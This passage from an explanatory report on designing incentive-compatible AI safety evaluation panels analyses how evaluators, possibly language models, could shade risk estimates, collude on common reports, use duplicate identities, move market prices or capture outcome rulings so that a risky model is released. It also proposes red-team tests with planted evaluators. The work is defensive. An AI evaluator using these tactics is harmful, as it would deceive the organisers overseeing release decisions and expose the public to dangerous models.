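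The organiser has to know how large the evaluator's stake is. If it knows each of the evaluator's possible gains only to within a range of width δ, the evaluator can gain up to 2δ by misreporting. Always using the same point in the range, such as the midpoint, lowers this to δ. If payments are the Brier score multiplied by k dollars, the evaluator's report will then be within √(δ/k) of its belief. With k at 1,000, a range $10 wide keeps the report within 0.10 of the belief, but a range $1,000 wide allows any report.

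Boutilier thinks a company's strategy chief would normally have some idea of what a division head stands to gain. That is plausible inside one company, but an outside organiser knows much less about what a consultancy hopes to earn from a developer over the next five years, and the consultancy and the developer may both prefer to keep that private.

The evaluator also has to agree to take part. A might decline the deduction, submit nothing and hope the organiser releases the model anyway. To prevent this, the organiser may have to offer A as much as the full difference between what the best and worst decisions are worth to A. Boutilier therefore advises consulting experts whose stakes are small or whose interests match the decision maker's. His guarantees cover a single expert, and he describes the strategic problems that arise with several experts in a market as challenging.

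Two of his other observations are easier to use. A misreport harms the organiser only if it changes the decision, so a scoring rule can impose its steepest penalties near the threshold, which is 0.15 here, and smaller ones elsewhere. The organiser can also keep the threshold secret. Evaluators then have to guess how far to distort their reports, which weakens the incentive to misreport but doesn't remove it.

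### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

The best field evidence on outside interests comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that changed these arrangements for some plants. Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, but true emissions were typically higher.

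The reform made auditors more truthful and greatly reduced the share of plants that they falsely reported as compliant. According to Harvard Business School's summary for managers, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, audits were 80% more likely to be falsely favorable when the plant had selected and paid the auditor. Plants that could no longer select and pay their auditors also cut their pollution, presumably because a good report had become harder to get without doing so.

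The experiment changed both who chose the auditors and who paid them, so these results don't show which change mattered more. An organiser can copy both changes by picking the evaluators itself and paying them from a fund that the developer finances but doesn't control. Anthropic's direct funding of Accenture's evaluation work is closer to the old Gujarat system, though that alone doesn't show that Accenture's findings are biased.

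Auditors in Gujarat were also easier to catch, because someone else could measure emissions from the same chimney. Nobody can measure a 5% risk that way. But the organiser can look for the same pattern of results clustered just below the threshold, since there is no reason for honest verdicts on many different models to cluster just below the release threshold.

### Prizes for the best score

Forecasting contests often reward only the best forecasters. A regulator that gives next year's contract to this year's most accurate evaluator is running such a contest, even if it never announces a prize.

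*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example of how a forecaster can gain by misreporting. Two forecasters compete for a prize. The first believes an event has a probability of 0.8, and the second believes 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which the first thinks has a 20% chance. If the first instead reports a probability above 0.9, they win whenever the event happens, which they think has an 80% chance.

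On Model M, honest reports would give the prize to A if no incident happened and to E if one did. D could never win with an honest report of 0.20. But D thinks there is an 80% chance of no incident, so its best strategy is to report a lower number than A, say 0.04. B and C have even more reason to do this, and A then has to go lower still. If all four end up at 0, the simple average falls to 0.12 and the organiser releases the model.

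People play these contests strategically. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball results, run by the data-science site Kaggle. He told Kaggle that he had modelled the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly best if the reports and outcomes fully determine the winner. Such a contest has only finitely many possible results, while a forecaster can choose among infinitely many reports, so some dishonest report must sometimes do as well as the honest one. They therefore award the prize by lottery. With n forecasters, each one's chance of winning is

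(1/n) × (1 + own score − mean score of the others).

Because the forecaster's own score enters this formula directly, a higher expected score always means a better chance of the prize. E would have a 33% chance of winning after an incident and 13% otherwise, while A's chances would be 14% and 22%. Honesty is best even for people who dislike risk, because they can only try to raise their chance of winning. But with a single question, nobody in a panel of five can have more than a 40% chance, so the prize usually goes to someone other than the best forecaster.

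With many independent questions, the organiser can hold a lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries, as in the weighting rule described earlier. As the number of questions grows, the best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100%. Honest reporting is still strictly the best strategy if forecasters believe that the answer to one question gives no information about the others, which is doubtful for successive versions of one AI model.

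*WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that the number of questions needed to find the best of n forecasters with this kind of lottery grows like n log n, compared with log n for an ordinary contest with honest entrants. The difference is modest for five evaluators but very large for a thousand. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues know of no serious contest that has used such a lottery.

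The WOMAC paper attributes the problem to noise in the outcomes. If the true risk is 0.05 and an incident happens anyway, someone who sensibly reported 0.06 scores badly and loses to someone who recklessly exaggerated the risk. The paper proves that, for a range of common patterns of error, honesty can be an equilibrium in an ordinary contest if the organiser scores forecasters against the true probability. Nobody knows that probability, so WOMAC estimates it. For each forecaster and question, it finds the peers who did best against real outcomes on the other questions, averages their forecasts on this one, and scores the forecaster by the distance from that average.

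The tests used one contest with 1,683 forecasters and 50 questions and another with 304 forecasters and 58 questions. In both, WOMAC scores on some questions predicted people's accuracy on ten further questions better than ordinary scores did. The most accurate reference was an average of roughly the best 5% of peers. But Srinivasan and colleagues haven't proved that WOMAC makes people honest, and the old data can't show whether it does. The method also doesn't suit Model M, because each evaluator has only four peers. If A, B, C and D all rely on the developer's faulty test results, E would get a lower WOMAC score for disagreeing with them.

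A simple average can be more accurate when forecasters strategically exaggerate than when they report honestly. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 paper by Kenneth Lichtendahl and others that found this under a standard model of shared and private information. Exaggeration works like extremising here, and it carries the same danger for rare events, where everyone exaggerates towards 0.

### Agreeing on a common report

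Under a proper scoring rule, a group can gain by misreporting together even when no member could gain by misreporting alone. Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, proved that for a yes-or-no event and any strictly proper scoring rule, people who disagree can always find a common report that earns them a higher total score than their honest reports would, whether or not the event happens.

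Suppose the organiser pays each evaluator $1,000 times one minus the Brier gap, and D and E agree to both report 0.40 instead of 0.20 and 0.60. Their joint payment is then $1,280 instead of $1,200 if there is an incident, and $1,680 instead of $1,600 if there isn't. They gain $80 either way and can divide it however they like. The gain grows with the square of their disagreement. If all five evaluators reported 0.21, they would gain $202 between them.

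The simple average stays at 0.21 because the colluders all report the average of their estimates. But they can profit from any common report between about 0.185 and 0.29, so the organiser can't rely on them choosing exactly 0.21. A median would rise from 0.10 to 0.21, which would block the release.

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, list other losses for the organiser. It can't see that the experts disagreed, which might have been a reason to consult more of them, apply its own weights to their reports, or build up a track record for each expert. These losses matter less to an organiser who only ever takes a simple average.

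Evaluators can collude without knowing it. Chun and Shachter point out that an intermediary, such as a web portal, could collect honest forecasts, submit a common figure in everyone's name and keep the difference. A consultancy that subcontracts work to several evaluators, or a company that queries several language models for a client, would be well placed to do this.

Wagers shift the cost to the honest evaluators. If everyone stakes $10 under the weighted-score mechanism, D and E make 48 cents in total by both reporting 0.40, and A, B and C each lose 16 cents. Only a group made up of the whole panel gains nothing, because the payouts must sum to zero. This collusion differs from the arbitrage described earlier, in which one participant profits alone by reporting a number between the others'.

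For years nobody knew whether a payment rule could reward honesty and also rule out guaranteed profits from collusion. An earlier design by Freeman and others came close by forbidding reports near 0 and 1, but the payments it needed grew exponentially as the forbidden zones shrank. Neyman and Roughgarden found a general solution. In its simplest version, which requires reports strictly between 0 and 1, each of m experts receives

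own quadratic score − (m − 1)² × quadratic score of the others' average report.

An expert can't affect the second term, so an expert acting alone still does best by reporting honestly. The multiplier makes a group's total payment depend only on its average report, and any change to that average lowers the group's payment under at least one outcome. D and E can still both report 0.40, but doing so no longer earns them anything extra.

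For five evaluators the multiplier is 16, so most of each evaluator's payment depends on how wrong the others are. When the others report low risks, they are most wrong if an incident occurs. At $1,000 a point, E would be paid about $12,600 more after an incident than after none, and even A, who thinks the model is safe, would be paid about $7,100 more. An organiser would be giving people with access to a possibly dangerous model a financial interest in an incident. Neyman and Roughgarden's full formula has an extra term that can reverse this interest but, under the permitted settings, can't make it small.

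The rule also allows schemes from which every member expects to profit on average, though not with certainty. Edwards (2024), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage*, claims to prevent these schemes by scoring evaluators in random pairs, but the proof for pairs covers only colluders who are matched with each other. D and E would still make their $80 whenever the draw matched them with other people.

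### One owner under several names

Sybilproofness keeps an evaluator from raising its payout with false identities, but it doesn't limit their influence on the decision.

Suppose the organiser takes a simple average and A registers three extra copies of itself, all reporting 0.05. The average of the eight reports is exactly 0.15, and the organiser releases the model. Every copy reports A's honest belief, so no proper scoring rule would penalise any of them. Weighting reports by wagers would stop this if A had to divide its own money among the copies, but not if the developer gave it more money.

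Sybilproofness also does not cover separate organisations that use the same method. Two companies could build evaluators on the same language model without telling each other or the organiser. Their agreement would then count for too much, even though neither had broken a rule. So besides checking identities, the organiser should ask each evaluator who owns it, who pays it and which models and test results it used, and should treat evaluators whose answers to these questions match as a single evaluator.

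### Moving a market price

A market offers a more direct way to influence the decision, because anyone with money can move the price. Defenders of markets reply that a manipulator loses money to better-informed traders, who push the price back. In 2006 Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter tested this in a laboratory by giving some traders a reason to want a high price. The other traders adjusted for this incentive, and prices were no less accurate than in markets without manipulators.

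*A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) explains why manipulation might even help. In its model, traders who are unsure which price the manipulator wants can profit by trading on good information, so more of them acquire it. The more uncertain they are about the manipulator's target, the more accurate the price can become. This requires outsiders who can investigate when it is profitable. On a safety panel, the five people with access to the model are already the only traders, and everyone knows that the developer wants a low price.

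Porter's later experiment with Deck and Lin, reported in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (2011), found instead that well-funded manipulators who cared only about the market price could ruin its accuracy and mislead observers who relied on it. So the 2006 result seems to depend on how much money the manipulators have and how badly they want to succeed.

An attempt to manipulate a market can do damage even if it fails. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, ran an experiment in which managers based decisions on market prices. When the market contained manipulators, managers underused the information in the price. Suspicion of manipulation also led to worse decisions, even when nobody had manipulated the market.

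In the largest field test, *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025), Rasooly and Rozzi randomly divided 817 markets on Manifold, a site where users trade in a currency that they could donate to charity, into three groups. They placed bets that pushed the price up by 5 percentage points in a third of the markets and down by 5 in another third, and they did not bet in the rest. They excluded any market that would have cost more than about $2 to move.

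| Time after the bets | Gap between raised and lowered markets |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 1 week | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

More than half the effect of a random bet remained after two months. In an earlier experiment with racetrack bets, Colin Camerer found that the effect vanished within about twenty minutes, but he cancelled his bets before the race, and racegoers learn the result almost at once.

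Markets with more traders recovered faster. After a week, those with more than the median number of traders had undone 33% of the change, and the others 17%. Markets undid 47% when the forecasting site Metaculus had the same question, which gave traders another estimate to consult, and 23% when it didn't. Neither difference quite reached the usual 5% significance level, so both could be chance. A smaller follow-up on 110 markets that used a currency exchangeable for dollars gave similar results. Prices there seemed to recover somewhat faster, but a gap remained on all six days for which Rasooly and Rozzi had complete data.

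Rasooly and Rozzi think their price changes persisted partly because traders learn from prices. Traders who treat the price as evidence of what others know will partly believe a false price instead of correcting it. This is a problem for a market among evaluators, because learning from the price is also the main reason to expect a market to do better than an average. Rasooly and Rozzi caution that their small changes may have lasted because the new prices looked plausible, and that larger changes might not persuade anyone.

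A small change in price can be enough to change a safety decision. Suppose the price of the Model M contract is 0.21 and the organiser uses Hanson's market maker with b at 1,000. Pushing the price down to 0.15 takes $336. If the true risk is 0.21 and nobody trades against the manipulator, they get back all but about $13 on average. The other evaluators can make the attack more expensive by repeatedly correcting the price, provided they are still watching when the organiser reads it. The organiser can make a last-minute push less effective by averaging the price over several weeks.

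### Ruling on the outcome

Someone who can't move a market's price may still be able to influence the ruling on a bet's outcome. In March 2025, the betting site Polymarket had a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. Holders of UMA, a digital token whose owners vote on disputed contracts, ruled that Ukraine had agreed, although the two governments had not yet signed anything. According to press reports, a single holder cast about a quarter of the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the ruling contradicted its clarification of the question, but gave no refunds.

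The weakness is that the same people can trade on a question, buy votes and decide the answer. The rules would therefore have allowed this holder to profit from the contract, though the reports don't prove that this happened. UMA also penalises holders who vote against the majority, which gives them a reason to vote as they expect others to.

The three arbitrators for the question about Model M should therefore get a flat fee and hold no contract or wager on the result. Anyone trying to buy the ruling would then have to bribe two of them. But the developer could still influence an arbitrator by offering future work, as it can with an evaluator.

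### What the defences cost

Collecting sealed reports takes almost no effort, and it forces evaluators to guess which report would change the decision. However, sealing doesn't stop evaluators from consistently shading their reports, because the formula p − wB/(2k) doesn't depend on the other verdicts. Sealing also works less well once a panel has met often enough for its members to predict one another's verdicts.

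Recusal, which means leaving out an evaluator with a known conflict, reduces accuracy less than one might expect. If the evaluators' errors are independent, going from five evaluators to four raises the typical error of the average by 12%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the increase is only 2%. Boutilier objects that decision makers often have to rely on people with a stake, and this is a problem when only the developer's own staff understand the system. In that case, the organiser can listen to their evidence but leave their estimates out of the average.

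Capping weights also sacrifices little, because unequal weights usually bring only small gains. If a cap lowers the largest weight from 0.40 to 0.25, the evaluator with that weight shades its report 38% less, and the effect of its shading on the combined probability falls by 61%.

Larger payments can reduce misreporting when evaluators have little at stake. Raising k from $1,000 to $10,000 cuts the shading in the first example from 0.20 to 0.02, but the organiser might then owe the panel up to $50,000 a question. Wagers can make the evaluators fund the payments instead, although some of them may leave. Neither approach is realistic when an evaluator has $100,000 at stake.

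Medians and *trimmed means*, which drop the highest and lowest reports before averaging the rest, limit the harm from an unidentified liar. The next table shows what happens if E hides the danger completely or A invents one.

| Rule | Honest reports | E reports 0 | A reports 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Median | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

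A single liar can reverse the decision under all three rules. E can get Model M released under the simple average, and A can get it blocked under the median or the trimmed mean. No evaluator acting alone can push this panel's median below 0.10. But the median and the trimmed mean both release the model even when everyone is honest, so an organiser who fears a missed danger more than a false alarm could instead keep the simple average and investigate any verdict that changes the decision by itself.

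Track records eventually expose an evaluator that consistently shades its probabilities. If it gives models a 0.05 chance of an incident and a quarter of them go on to have one, about twenty resolved questions are usually enough to show that something is wrong. The record doesn't show whether the evaluator is dishonest or just mistaken, but the organiser should stop relying on its numbers either way.

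An organiser can also test its defences by having one evaluator give its true verdict to an outsider and submit a false one. The organiser's staff combine the reports as usual. The outsider then reveals the true verdict, and the organiser recalculates the result before deciding anything. This takes almost no effort with language models, and Zheng and Zhang tested their weights in much the same way. With outside organisations, it takes some of their time and goodwill.

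A planted evaluator who only follows instructions makes the test too easy, because a real one would study the rules and lie only when there was some benefit. A more realistic test would offer the planted evaluator a bonus for changing the decision without being identified. If a $1,000 bonus is enough to get Model M released, the developer could probably buy the same result for about that much.
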